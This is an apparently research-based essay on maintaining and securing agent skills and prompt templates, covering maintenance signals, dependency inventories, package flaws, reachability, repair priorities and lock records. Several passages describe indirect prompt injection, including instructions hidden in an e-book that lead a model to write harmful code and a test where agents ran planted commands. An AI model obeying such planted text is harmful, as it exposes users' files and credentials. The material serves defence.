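A recent change is not good evidence of maintenance either. In *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 77,773 commits in 1,926 repositories of plugins for Claude Code, which are packages that can combine skills with commands and other extensions. Only 6.0% of the repositories had a single commit. Routine "chore" commits made up 21.0% of all commits, which Hereiz and colleagues take as a sign that developers return to maintain their plugins.

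The content of those commits makes this less reassuring. In a sample of 80 chore commits that the researchers read, 51 raised a version number and another 19 touched a plugin file only as a side effect of other work. A higher version number doesn't show that anyone tried the skill, and a new release can leave a known flaw in place. Test commits made up about 0.5% of the total. Labels can also understate the work. About 80% of the commits first classed as documentation added or corrected instructions that the agent follows, so an adopter has to look at what changed as well as the label.

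The effect of a revision depends on what it changes. Wang and colleagues gave 16 open models the old and new versions of the same skills, along with requests to which a newly added rule applied. Each rule named something concrete, such as a command or a file path. The models followed it in about 25% of answers with the old version and 66% with the new one. Agents working in a sandbox also improved, but by less. Revisions that changed only prose or examples barely affected how well models followed existing rules. An AI agent or other automated program had signed 37.6% of all the revision commits, so frequent revisions may not reflect much human attention.

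Even changes made for security often had no measurable effect. Huang and colleagues manually checked the commits their model labelled as security improvements, kept 876, and ran two scanners on each skill before and after the change. With Cisco's scanner, the number of high or critical findings fell after 133 commits (15.2%) and rose after 110 (12.5%). With Snyk's, it fell after 95 (10.8%) and rose after 64 (7.3%).

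The other 87% did not necessarily fail. The count of serious findings cannot fall if the scanner found none to begin with, and scanners both miss real problems and report false ones. But an adopter worried about a particular flaw should check for it directly rather than rely on the commit message.

Maintainers can also remain active while avoiding difficult work. The essay *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* calls this the "burnout plateau". The maintainer still accepts typo fixes and routine updates, and sometimes thanks people for reporting a problem, but anything that needs proper debugging or a design decision stays open indefinitely. A project can go on like this for years and still pass any test based on the date of its last commit.

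### How prompt templates change

The evidence on prompt templates comes mainly from prompts built into applications, which may receive more attention than those in a shared library. For *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 GitHub repositories. They chose projects with at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of development, and studied prompts that had changed, so their results, like Huang and colleagues', cannot show how often prompts are neglected. Additions were the most common kind of edit, at 30.1%, while removals made up only 8.8%.

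Developers made 59.7% of the prompt-changing commits while adding features to the program and 18.9% while fixing bugs. These shares are rough, because a language model sorted the commits using an approach with a reported accuracy of 51%. If they are approximately right, prompts tend to change when someone is already working on the software around them. A template in a public library has no such software around it, so its author doesn't have this occasion to revisit it.

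The reasons for a change are hard to recover afterwards. Only 204 of 931 commit messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were no more informative than "Tweak prompts". Of the 62 that gave details, three described an adaptation to new technology, such as "adjust prompt for gpt-4-turbo". Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in skill histories, where 0.4% of commit subjects included a model version and 4.2% of the 120 commits an annotator read were aimed at a particular model or platform. Authors may adapt to new models more often than they record in commit messages, but an adopter can rarely tell from the history which model a template was written for.

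Tests were even scarcer. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to rerun the prompts of 101 projects that had documented a prompt change, and found usable tests or example inputs in seven. Without tests, an edit can easily make a prompt worse. The researchers confirmed 15 changes that introduced a contradiction. After one of these changes, the prompt called for code in chunks of 150 lines and then for the next 400 lines.

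Some updates happen because a provider withdraws a model. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), between 58% and 74% of such migrations were reactive, depending on the type of application. In applications that only send prompts, the median migration changed two files and six lines, too few for much reworking of the prompts. A recent switch to a new model is therefore poor evidence that anyone re-tested the wording. The team described in *Prompt Migration* (2025) tested its prompts and found that newer models needed more structured ones, which grew from a few lines to a page.

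There is no standard update interval for judging whether a skill or template that hasn't changed recently is still maintained. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers actively revise their standing instruction files for coding agents. But *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found no clear patterns in when or how often one such file, AGENTS.md, changes.

### A graded checklist

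An adopter can judge maintenance better from four signs than from the date. The signs are listed here from weakest to strongest. This order is a judgement based on how directly each sign relates to whether the skill works, because none of these studies tested how well the signs predict future corrections. A notice that the author has stopped maintaining the skill overrides the first two signs.

| Grade | Sign | What to look for with `invoice-archive` |
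|---|---|---|
| 1 | A named owner | A person or team that adopters can contact |
| 2 | Answered issues | A reported fault that led to a correction |
| 3 | A stated model and tool version | The release of `billtool` and the model that the author used |
| 4 | A dated test result | The tasks, versions, date and outcome of a test |

A named owner gives the adopter someone to ask, though the owner may not reply. The skill format has no field for an owner, but the author's name can go in the optional `metadata` block. Gao and colleagues found this block in 13% of skills from a public registry and 10% of those kept in projects. A team is a better owner than one person. *MALTA* (2026) summarises research showing that projects relying on very few contributors are more likely to be abandoned.

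Issues show how the owner responds when something goes wrong. Even good maintainers leave some reports unanswered. *What About Our Bug?* examined 30,340 bug reports in 500 of the npm packages that other packages depend on most, and found a median responsiveness of 70%, with the middle half of projects between 55% and 89%. One neglected report therefore means little, especially as a bug may stay open because of a constraint in another package. Several clear reports of wrong results, all unanswered for months, are more worrying. A fix is better evidence of maintenance than a friendly reply, given how long a burnout plateau can last. Many skills will have no issues, in which case the adopter can open one asking whether the skill works with the current `billtool` and see how the owner responds.

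If a skill states the model and tool version its author used, the adopter can work out when the author's claim stopped applying. If the author used version 4 of `billtool` and the adopter has version 5, the skill needs checking even if it was changed yesterday. The model matters too, because *Beyond Gain* (2026) argues that whether a skill is still needed has to be judged separately for each model that uses it. Few authors provide this information. Gao and colleagues found the `compatibility` field in only 3% to 4% of skills.

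A dated test result is the strongest sign that a skill is still maintained because it concerns what the skill does. The most useful kind compares an agent's results with and without the skill. Some registries have begun to require this comparison before they list or sign a skill, according to *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026). Chettupalli and Dingari warn that skill authors can resubmit after failing, so it helps to know how many attempts came before the pass. The verification steps in 35.2% of skills only have the agent check its own work on each run, so they are not test results.

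A test result applies only to the versions tested and doesn't help predict what the author will do next year. But adopters can repeat the test without the author's help, so a tested skill with no owner is sometimes safer than an untested one with a friendly owner.

How many of these signs an adopter should require depends on what would happen if the skill stopped working. *Designing Abandabot*, a study based on interviews with 22 open-source maintainers, found four main factors that make an abandoned dependency matter: how deeply it is built into the project, whether alternatives exist, how important its function is, and outside pressures. A proofreading checklist scores low on most of these, and an adopter who can edit plain text may reasonably use it even if it shows none of the four signs. `invoice-archive` handles financial records and can delete files, so an adopter who cannot find a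 recent test for it should run one. If it also has no responsive owner, the adopter should plan to maintain a copy, which will not automatically receive any later corrections from the author.

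## Tracing what a skill depends on and choosing which flaws to fix

Anyone who maintains a copy of `invoice-archive` also has to monitor its dependencies. The maintainer first lists the packages, services and other skills it needs, including transitive dependencies, which are needed only by other dependencies. Checking this list against public databases of known flaws usually produces more warnings than one person can investigate, so the maintainer has to decide which flaws to fix first.

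### Finding dependencies in prose

For ordinary software, this kind of inventory is called a software bill of materials (SBOM), and it lists the name and version of every component in a program. Existing tools build an SBOM from the files where a project declares its packages, but the Agent Skills format has no field for dependencies, and Google Cloud's skill registry records them only as free text. Some skill authors add unofficial fields such as `dependencies` or `requires`. Jia and colleagues found fields like these in 1.40% of the 1.43 million skills they analysed, although 36.60% of the skills depended on at least one package, service or other skill.

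The researchers wrote a program called SkillDepAnalyzer to find the undeclared dependencies. It separates the front matter from the instructions and collects clues from both, such as install commands, web addresses and package names. It then examines the text around each clue, because a package name in an example or troubleshooting tip does not mean the skill needs the package.

An instruction to install a package, like step 1 of `invoice-archive`, is strong evidence of a dependency, while a mere mention is weaker evidence. Step 2 runs `billtool` without explaining where it comes from, so the program would look for a package with exactly that name in the relevant registry. It would count `billtool` as a dependency only if the package existed and the surrounding text suggested that the skill needs it. The program keeps doubtful clues in its output as notes, separate from the list of dependencies.

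The program is stricter about other skills because many share names. It confirms a match by repository and path where it can. Step 4 gives only the name `csv-cleanup`, so that skill would count only if the program found a match on the user's computer or in its collection of known skills. For services, it looks for signs such as a web address or an MCP server, a program that connects agents to an outside tool or data source through a shared protocol.

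It then looks up what each dependency itself depends on. For a package, it checks what is already installed on the computer or queries the package registry. For a skill, it repeats the whole analysis and adds the result to the inventory. It keeps a list of the skills it has visited, since two skills that refer to each other would otherwise cause an endless loop. It records services but doesn't trace their dependencies, because outsiders can't see what a web service runs on. The finished inventory can be converted to SPDX and CycloneDX, the two most common SBOM formats, so existing security tools can read it.

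An adopter with one short skill can make the first layer of the inventory by hand:

| Dependency | Kind | What the skill states | What the adopter still has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sheetread` | Package | Name and version | The packages it installs |
| `billtool` | Command-line tool | Name | Its source and version |
| `codes.example.com` | Service | Address | Who runs it |
| `csv-cleanup` | Skill | Name | Its repository, path and version, and everything it needs |

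The last row can take longer than the other three together.

### How accurate the inventories are

Jia and colleagues tested their program on 500 skills. Two researchers independently listed each skill's dependencies, recording totals of 1,583 and 1,590, and agreed on 1,581. Of the dependencies the program reported, 92% were correct (precision), and it found 98% of those on the researchers' final list (recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.95. It also had an F1 score of 0.95 on 100 skills whose dependencies ran three to five levels deep.

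Conventional SBOM tools did much worse. The best of five scored 0.58 on packages alone, and none could detect dependencies on skills or services. The language model DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 0.52 with a fixed prompt. It often listed things that were related to the skill but not required, and it missed skills that the text referred to only by a file path.

The program may be less precise on skills in general than on the 500 test skills. The researchers chose those 500 to represent every kind of dependency well, but nearly two thirds of the 1.43 million skills have no dependency that the program could confirm. Each skill without dependencies is another chance for a false match. A mistake near the top of a long chain also matters more than one at the end, because a wrongly matched skill brings in everything it needs.

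When a skill does come with a list of packages, the kind of list greatly affects how many packages a tool can find. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, gave two SBOM tools the hand-written package list of `gym`, a popular Python library. The list named 15 packages, but the tools recognised only the five with an exact version. The researchers then generated a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and transitive package, and both tools found the same 32 packages.

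Authors could also declare more themselves. *Skills Are Not Islands* recommends separate fields for packages, skills and services, each with a source and version. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) would add the capabilities each version of a skill needs at run time, so that an installer could refuse any version that needs more than the adopter's security policy allows. Until authors adopt such declarations, somebody has to infer most of the inventory.

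### How three dependencies become 1,938

Services are the most common kind of dependency. Jia and colleagues found that 22.25% of skills directly use an outside service, 15.48% a package and 8.92% another skill. An adopter who runs only a package scanner will therefore miss much of what skills rely on.

A small number of packages and skills receive a disproportionate share of the use. Jia and colleagues measured this with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items are used equally and approaches 1 as use concentrates on a few. It was 0.944 for packages and 0.925 for skills, compared with 0.87 for npm in an earlier study. Despite this concentration, repairing the most popular items would be worthwhile but would leave most of the links untouched, because the 20 most-used skills account for 14.12% of the links between skills and the 20 most-used packages for about 8.8% of the links to packages.

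The number of transitive dependencies varies enormously between skills. A common measure is amplification, the number of transitive dependencies divided by the number of direct ones. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, defines it so that it still works for a project with no direct dependencies:

```
amplification = transitive / max(direct, 1)
```

One of the most extreme cases is `windows-95-web-designer`, a skill that uses three other skills directly and declares no packages. Those three use further skills, which need packages, and the full inventory has 1,938 components, including 1,754 packages. Apart from the three direct dependencies, 1,935 components are transitive, or 645 for each direct one. Because the skill declares no packages itself, the formula divides by one instead of zero, which gives a package amplification of 1,754.

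Few skills are this extreme. The median amplification is 0.5, meaning one transitive dependency for every two direct ones, though the top 1% of skills reach at least 130.5. For comparison, Arafat's averages for popular projects are 1.50 for Python packages on PyPI, 4.32 for npm and 24.70 for Maven, the main registry for Java. The totals for skills include optional dependencies, so an agent using `windows-95-web-designer` would not necessarily install or run all 1,754 packages.

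Skills with large inventories tend to coordinate a workflow by calling other skills for each stage. Their own text can be short and harmless, so a reviewer who reads only that text will miss nearly everything the agent may use. In the full inventories, skills inherited 71.87% of their npm packages and 73.33% of their PyPI packages from other skills. For example, 1,495 skills directly declare `rimraf`, a JavaScript package that deletes folders, and another 5,160 inherit it. If `rimraf` had a serious flaw, searching for its name in SKILL.md files would miss most of the affected skills.

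Some skills also depend on each other. Of the skills with dependencies, 30.41% have such a loop somewhere in their inventory. One suite for handling Bitcoin contains 140 skills that refer to one another. An adopter who installs one of them should check and update the group together, since a correction to one may contradict the others.

Reviewing only the top-level skill can also miss malicious ones. When Jia and colleagues compared their inventories with public lists of malicious skills, they found 194 skills connected to a listed one. Of these, 26 (13.4%) were connected only through dependencies. That is about one in 55,000 skills overall, and even these 26 are uncertain because the program matches skills partly by name.

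The results for packages need similar care. Of the 3,413 skills with `axios` in their inventory, 3,345 inherited it. Attackers had compromised this JavaScript package, but its presence alone doesn't show that a skill installs one of the malicious releases. On inspection, Jia and colleagues found install instructions with no version number, which fetch whatever release is available that day. An adopter can use an inventory without versions to decide where to look, but not to determine whether anything needs fixing.

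### Flaws present at publication

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of known flaws in skills and covers all 48,682 that ClawHub listed in March 2026. It used a scanner that compares package versions with public advisories, but only 3,188 skills had a suitable machine-readable package list for it to check. The scanner could work out exact versions for 3,128 of these skills, of which 1,555 (49.6%) used at least one package version with a known flaw.

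Those 1,555 skills make up 3.2% of the registry, though the true share is probably higher. The scanner cannot detect packages mentioned only in the instructions, so it would find nothing to check in `invoice-archive`. Among skills with npm packages, it also skipped the 69.6% that had no lock file.

Of the 1,555 affected skills, 1,217 (78.3%) already had at least one publicly known flaw when their authors published them. The flaws had typically been public for 676 days by then, and in 98.6% of cases a fixed release was available. In ordinary npm packages, by contrast, 93% of flaws entered a project before anyone had disclosed them, according to earlier research that Li and colleagues cite.

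The 78.3% partly reflects how the scanner works. If an author gives only a package's name, the scanner chooses a version, which may not be the one an adopter would get. When Li and colleagues counted only versions that authors specified, the share fell to 57.1% (435 of 762 skills).

Li and colleagues traced 1,350 exact references to flawed versions of Python packages and found that 1,158 of them (85.8%) came from files committed by five authors. These authors had used `pip freeze`, a command that lists every package in a Python installation, whether or not the skill needs it. One author had copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills. An adopter who finds a list like this can often remove most of the warnings by deleting packages that the skill never uses.

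AI agents may introduce outdated package versions when they help write skills. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 programming tasks that would usually require a package. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%, often because they wrote a version number from memory. The paper's tool, also called YUL, checks each choice against the package registry, blocks outdated versions and gives the agent the current number. With YUL on, Opus ended up using the latest release after 93% of its outdated choices, and DeepSeek did so after 96%.

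This explanation for the ClawHub results has weaknesses. An outdated version does not necessarily have a known flaw. More importantly, the two agents chose no outdated versions in their combined 61 Python and npm runs, mostly because they used installation commands that look up the latest release. Most of the errors came from GitHub Actions, a service for automating work on a repository, where the agents had no such command. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that agents working on ordinary software projects chose a version with a known flaw for 2.46% of the packages they added or updated. That rate is higher than the rate for humans, but far too low to account for flaws in half of the skills scanned.

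Agents are also unlikely to catch a flawed version that someone else has chosen. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a project specified flawed versions, and every agent configuration installed them in all 30 of its runs without detecting the problem.

### Updates that leave the flaws in place

Six months after their first scan, Li and colleagues returned to the 1,279 affected skills that ClawHub still listed. They could recheck 16,153 pairs of a skill and an advisory, and 88.7% were still present. Authors had upgraded or removed the flawed package in only 1.7%. Yet 55% of the affected skills had a new version by then, compared with 43% of all skills. Many authors were evidently still working on their skills but not updating the packages.

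Counting combinations gives more weight to skills with many flaws. One long, neglected list copied into 40 skills can contribute thousands of uncorrected entries, so the 1.7% is not the share of authors who fixed something. The figure is still low enough that waiting for the author's next release is a poor way to get rid of a known flaw.

Authors may respond better when somebody reports a specific problem. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 107 of the 17,022 skills it examined from SkillsMP had passwords or access keys written into their files. After the researchers disclosed the leaks, developers corrected 91.6% of them. This figure is only loosely comparable with the 1.7%, because a leaked key exposes its owner to theft or an unexpected bill, while an old package mainly endangers other people. But it suggests that an adopter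 who finds a serious flaw should report it rather than assume that a silent author would refuse to help. The correction may not reach everyone, since the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

### Which package flaws an attacker can reach

An advisory usually concerns one function in a package that may contain thousands. If the skill never uses that function, the flaw may do no harm. Security researchers call a flaw reachable when a program can run the faulty code. In their test for skills, Li and colleagues also required that input from the agent could reach that code, because an attacker's text would arrive that way. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page or an email and wait for an agent to read them (indirect prompt injection).

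A much simpler test is whether the skill loads the flawed package when it runs. Of 21,012 combinations of a skill and a flaw, only 5,139 (24%) met this condition. In another 9,239, the skill listed the package but never loaded it. The rest came from tools used only during development or from test files.

Li and colleagues then compared the skills' code with the function named in each advisory. The agent's input could reach the flawed function in 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%. A second researcher checked a sample of 50 skills and agreed on 49. Many of the flaws in these 47 skills were limited. Fifteen skills could leak a password through the `requests` package, but only on a computer that stores passwords in a particular file. Only five had a more dangerous type of flaw, such as one that lets an attacker run code or read files outside the intended folder.

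Research on ordinary software also finds that many warnings concern unused code. Zhou and colleagues manually checked 113 warnings from 16 projects and found that nine were real and 104 (92.0%) were false alarms. Checking whether each project used the affected functions cut the list to 42 warnings, including all nine real ones. *CAPE* (2026) analysed 6,138 warnings in 30 projects and judged 43.3% unreachable. The average was 53.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript projects but 27.4% for Python projects, which tend to install fewer unused packages.

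Someone still has to find out which function is faulty. Zhou and colleagues note that most advisories don't name it in a form software can read. The database for the Go programming language does, and an automatic check there reduced 121 warnings to 31. For the Python and JavaScript packages common in skills, a person or a language model often has to read the advisory and the code that fixed the problem.

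### Flaws in the skill's own files

A skill's own scripts are a more direct target because they receive the agent's input by design. Li and colleagues flagged 848 skills whose scripts seemed to pass that input to a command or run it as code. They read all 848 and confirmed the problem in 315, about 0.6% of the registry.

One of these skills helps people read e-books. It sends extracts from the book to a language model, which writes a short program to find the chapters, and the skill then runs that program. An attacker could hide instructions in the book for the model to add harmful code, which the skill would run with access to the user's passwords and files. This attack could work even if none of the skill's packages had a flaw.

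Li and colleagues tried to exploit 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. They succeeded with 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own code, including all 21 that let an attacker run commands or code. They could not exploit any of the 14 flaws in packages. The researchers picked cases to cover different types of flaw and fed the harmful input to the skills themselves, so 21 of 22 is not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The test does show that these scripts do little to stop harmful input once it reaches them.

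Whether an attacker's input reaches a flaw in a skill depends on the agent. In a further test, Li and colleagues gave an agent a random sample of 200 of the flagged skills, along with content containing a planted command. The command ran in 97 cases (48.5%), but nearly always because the agent had put the attacker's text into its own command line, where it ran before the skill started. The attack reached a flaw in the skill in only ten cases (5.0%).

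These tests used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is far behind the models in current agents. Current agents might refuse more of the planted commands, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of today's attack rate. The 3.0% for package flaws came from reading code, so it does not depend on a model's behaviour.

The live test also suggests a repair that does not depend on how well a model recognises attacks. Li and colleagues reran the 97 successful attacks with a tool that passes the agent's text to the skill without letting the command line interpret it first. The planted command ran in ten cases, compared with 92 when they repeated the test with the original setup. The agent's developer can make this change once, and it will apply to every skill. The remaining ten cases needed repairs to the skills themselves.

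Secrets can also leak without an attack on the code. When a script prints a password or key, the text enters the agent's working context, and a later prompt injection may extract it. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Chen and colleagues ran the suspicious skills in a set of 17,022 with fake credentials and found 352 that exposed secrets this way. Li and colleagues read the code of skills in a set of 48,682 and confirmed only 22, though they estimated that they had missed about 125 more. The two studies used different registries and definitions, and running skills also reveals secrets that appear only at run time. The fix is usually to delete or mask one line of output.

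A skill's instructions need checking as well as its scripts. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 ClawHub skills have a risky installation step in SKILL.md, such as downloading a script and running it immediately, while about 40 have one in a separate installation script. A scan limited to code would miss most of these risks, even though the agent may follow the steps in SKILL.md.

### An order of repair

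These findings support dealing with problems in roughly this order:

1. Exposed secrets. If a skill's files contain a working password or key, its owner should cancel it at the service that issued it, since deleting the line does not remove it from other copies. Adopters should remove any line that prints their own secrets.
2. Scripts or instructions that run text from outside, including installation steps that download and run a file.
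3. Package flaws that the agent's input can reach, starting with those that let an attacker run code or read files.
4. Other flaws in packages that the skill loads.
5. Packages that the skill lists but never loads. The maintainer can usually delete these, which also shortens the next list of warnings.

Li and colleagues likewise advise registries to rank flaws in a skill's own code above warnings about its packages and, before notifying authors, to ignore packages that the skill never loads. The case for this is strong for a registry with tens of thousands of skills, because an author who receives 50 warnings, of which perhaps one matters, is likely to ignore them all.

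The main argument against the order is that tools for judging reachability can be badly wrong. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) tested a method that examines code without running it and maps which functions call which others. They used two Python programs. In the first, the method classed 123 functions as unreachable, but 113 of them executed when the researchers ran the program. In the second, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran.

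The errors came from common features of Python. For example, a program can store a function in a variable and call it later, and the map then loses the connection. One missing connection also cuts off everything beyond it, so restoring four would have made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The method had dismissed five security warnings in the first program, and all five concerned code that ran.

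Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski studied these two programs because the automatic map disagreed with one drawn by hand, so the error rates are probably higher than for Python programs in general. But the paper also cites a tool for npm that missed 47.6% of the cases identified by hand. The 3.0% in the ClawHub study is more trustworthy than a purely automatic result because people checked the code, but an adopter who relies on a scanner won't have that check.

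The usual method traces the code in a skill's folder, but an agent can also write new code during a task, which is another difficulty these studies do not measure. `invoice-archive`, for example, has no scripts. The agent installs `sheetread` on the skill's instructions and may then call any function in the package that seems useful. Nobody can list those calls in advance, so finding that the skill's files never use the flawed function would give little reassurance.

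It can also take longer to investigate a flaw than to fix it. A fixed release already existed for 98.6% of the flaws that were public when the skill appeared, and upgrading may only require changing a version number. Someone responsible for a single skill with six packages should probably upgrade them all and test the result rather than work out which flaws are reachable. Ranking flaws becomes useful when there are too many skills to upgrade at once, or when a new release would break a script. Even then, warnings about flaws judged unreachable should stay on the list at a lower priority.

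For `invoice-archive`, the flaw in `sheetread` 2.3.1 should be among the first to fix, because it lets a specially made invoice run commands and the skill processes invoices from other people. The flaw is clearly reachable, so the adopter should not delay the fix just because most flaws across ClawHub are not. The adopter should replace 2.3.1 in step 1 with the fixed version, then check whether `csv-cleanup` reinstalls the old one. The adopter's copy will then differ from the author's, so someone will have to decide what to do when the author publishes a new version.

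## Choosing between copying, pinning and automatic updates

When version 1.3 of `invoice-archive` comes out, an adopter who has already repaired step 1 can ignore it, examine it before switching, or let a program install it overnight.

Copying the folder and editing it freely is the simplest choice, but the copy gets corrections only if someone checks the original for them. Pinning records where the skill came from and keeps it at one version, including any flaws, until someone selects another version. Automatic updates bring corrections without any work, but they also bring the author's mistakes and changes that suit only the author's setup. They install whatever the address's current owner publishes, even if that owner is a stranger who registered an abandoned account name (repository hijacking).

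Pinning a skill, like copying it, puts a copy on the adopter's disk. The practical difference is that pinning also records which version was copied, so the adopter can compare the copy with the original months later.

### How far copies fall behind

Gao and colleagues measured how often people return to the original. They compared the 18,463 skills they had retrieved from skills.sh with 23,199 skills kept in 5,876 software projects on GitHub. If a project's skill had the same `name` as one in the registry, they scored how much text the two files shared:

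```
similarity = 2 × L / (length of A + length of B)

L = length of the longest sequence of characters found
    in both files in the same order, gaps allowed
```

Identical files score 1. The researchers matched each project's skill to the registry skill with the highest score and rejected matches below 0.1. To test this threshold, they sampled 30 pairs scoring between 0.1 and 0.3 and judged 28 to be real copies. All 30 sampled pairs below 0.1 were unrelated. The method found 3,709 copies, of which 2,462 were for software engineering.

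Projects had adopted 1,841 of those 2,462 skills (75%) almost word for word, with a score above 0.99. Even a copy this close can behave differently from the original. For example, deleting "Ask the user before deleting any original file." from a 5,000-character skill still leaves a score of 0.995.

Projects had altered the other 621 when first adding them. Gao and colleagues read 188 of these and found that adopters had changed the licence, authorship or similar details in 17.6%, often by removing them. Such edits make it harder to find the original later.

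By 4 May 2026, projects had never edited 1,295 of the 2,462 copies. In 40.2% of these cases, the author had changed the original after the project adopted it, and the copy never received the change. Another 689 skills had changed on both sides, and 429 of those copies had diverged from the original. Together, these figures give the share of copies that had fallen behind or gone their own way:

```
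never edited locally, original changed:   0.402 × 1,295 ≈ 521
edited on both sides and diverged:                        429
combined share:           (521 + 429) / 2,462 = 0.386, or 39%
```

The 39% is a rough estimate. The two groups it combines cannot overlap, because the first contains only unedited copies, but the sum assumes that all 429 diverged copies missed an upstream change, which the study did not establish. Gao and colleagues compared each copy with its original at the first upstream change after adoption and counted a score below 0.99 as divergence. A project that took the author's correction but kept extensive edits of its own could therefore be counted as having missed the change. Other errors lower the figure, because a copy could miss a one-line correction and still score above 0.99, or match at the first change and miss the second. The calculation also assumes that skills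 moved from the registry to the projects rather than the reverse, and it leaves out copies that adopters renamed.

It also includes skills whose authors had published nothing new. Authors had changed 1,210 of the originals after adoption (521 plus 689), so 79% of the copies with an update available had not received it or had diverged.

Huang and colleagues found that about half of the changes they labelled improved something that already worked, so not every missed change was a correction. Some adopters may also have read a new version and declined it. But an adopter who never compares the two versions cannot know whether they are missing a typo fix or a security fix. Gao and colleagues recommend setting up alerts for upstream changes.

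### What a version number can promise

Many software packages follow semantic versioning, which gives each release a three-part number, as in `sheetread` 2.3.1. The author raises the last part for a fix, the middle part for a new feature, and the first part for a breaking change, which may stop programs written for the old version from working. The convention suits code because a package offers a defined set of functions, and its author can test whether they still give the same results.

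A skill has no such boundary, because any word in it may affect what the model does. If the author of `invoice-archive` added "by payment date" to step 2, the agent might export a different set of invoices. Moving a line can also reverse its meaning without changing a word. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) gives an invented release skill in which a line about pushing without confirmation appears under two headings, as an instruction under "Workflow" and as a prohibition under "Never".

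Wang and colleagues found that large edits to prose and examples can also have little effect, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to which version number the author should raise.

A version number can identify a particular text and indicate how much the author thinks has changed. It doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave as before, especially because the same text may produce different behaviour with another model.

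Most skills do not declare a version. Jia and colleagues found one in only 20.12% of the 1.43 million skills they analysed. Of the marketplaces that *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined, only ClawHub supplied version information. There, 969 software-engineering skills had a single version and 12 had more than 20, with a maximum of 72. Some of the long version histories consisted of repeated releases with no substantive change.

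### Which changes should count as breaking

Authors could make the first number useful by raising it whenever an update lets the agent do something that the adopter has not already accepted. Four kinds of change meet that test:

| Breaking change | Example in `invoice-archive` | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| New permission | The skill searches the user's mailbox for invoices | The agent reads private messages |
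| New tool or service | An online converter replaces `billtool` | Invoices leave the computer |
| Changed trigger | The description adds "or mentions a receipt" | The agent loads the skill for more requests |
| Removed confirmation | Step 5 disappears | The agent deletes originals without asking |

This scheme is a proposal, and it would be useful only if major versions stayed fairly rare. The changes that Gao and colleagues coded give some idea of how often that version bump would be needed. Instructions about interacting with the user, which include confirmation steps, changed in 1.6% of the altered copies and in 1.2% of a second sample, made up of 256 skills that showed no link to the registry. Treating a removed confirmation as a breaking change would therefore add very few major versions.

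Changes to a skill's triggers are harder to classify. Text about a skill's scope and activation changed in 38.8% of the first sample and 42.0% of the second. The first figure covers edits that projects made when they adopted a skill, which may differ from what an author changes in a release. The second compares a skill's first and last versions, so a single release would contain fewer such changes. Even so, if every reworded description led to a major version, adopters would soon stop paying attention. It makes more sense to count a new description as breaking only when it makes the skill activate for a new kind of request.

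Adding a tool to a skill's optional `allowed-tools` field may remove a permission prompt that users used to see, because the Agent Skills specification describes the listed tools as pre-approved to run. Support for the field varies between agents. The documentation for *@skills*, the installer that skills.sh uses, marks it as unsupported in Kiro CLI and Zencoder, so the addition could have no effect there. Skill authors cannot know which agent each adopter uses, so they should treat the addition as a breaking change for everyone.

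Renaming a blank in a prompt template or changing the format of the reply would also be a breaking change, because either could disrupt a program that fills in the template or reads the reply.

Authors may overlook these rules or deliberately ignore them. Adopters can read each update and classify it themselves using the same four categories, regardless of its version number.

### A lock record for the example

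A lock record is a file listing the exact version, source and content hash of everything a skill uses. It lets a colleague rebuild the same setup and gives the adopter a fixed point for later comparisons. Here is one for the adopter's edited copy of `invoice-archive`, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```
skill: invoice-archive
source:
  repository: example-org/office-skills
  path: skills/invoice-archive
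  declared_version: "1.2"
  commit: 4f2c9e1...
content:
  original_sha256: 9b1d07...
  installed_sha256: c83e5a...
  local_changes: step 1 installs sheetread 2.3.2, not 2.3.1
dependencies:
  - package: sheetread
    registry: PyPI
    version: 2.3.2
    sha256: 51f0ab...
  - tool: billtool
    source: packages.example.com/billtool
    version: 4.6.0
    sha256: d20c77...
  - skill: csv-cleanup
    repository: example-org/office-skills
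    path: skills/csv-cleanup
    commit: 4f2c9e1...
    sha256: 77e2c4...
    lock_record: csv-cleanup.lock
  - service: codes.example.com/v1/tax
    checked: 2026-12-01
    saved_reply_sha256: 0ad96b...
tested:
  date: 2026-12-01
  agent: example-agent 3.2
  model: example-model-5
  result: 20 of 20 sample invoices correct
```

The commit identifies one saved state of the author's repository. It is more reliable than the declared version because the author can change the text and leave the version at 1.2. The content hash identifies the folder's files independently of the repository, so it is still useful if the author deletes the project. This record needs two content hashes because the adopter has edited the skill.

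With the commit, the adopter can also combine their edits with the author's later ones. A merge tool can compare the adopter's copy and the new 1.3 with the original 1.2 to identify who changed which line. Without the original, the tool can show that the `sheetread` versions differ, but not whether the adopter raised the version or the author lowered it.

`csv-cleanup` has its own lock record because it may install further packages. The adopter cannot pin the tax-code service from outside, so they save a reply that was correct on the day of the test to compare with later replies. The `tested` block records which model and agent produced the result, so the adopter can tell when to repeat the test.

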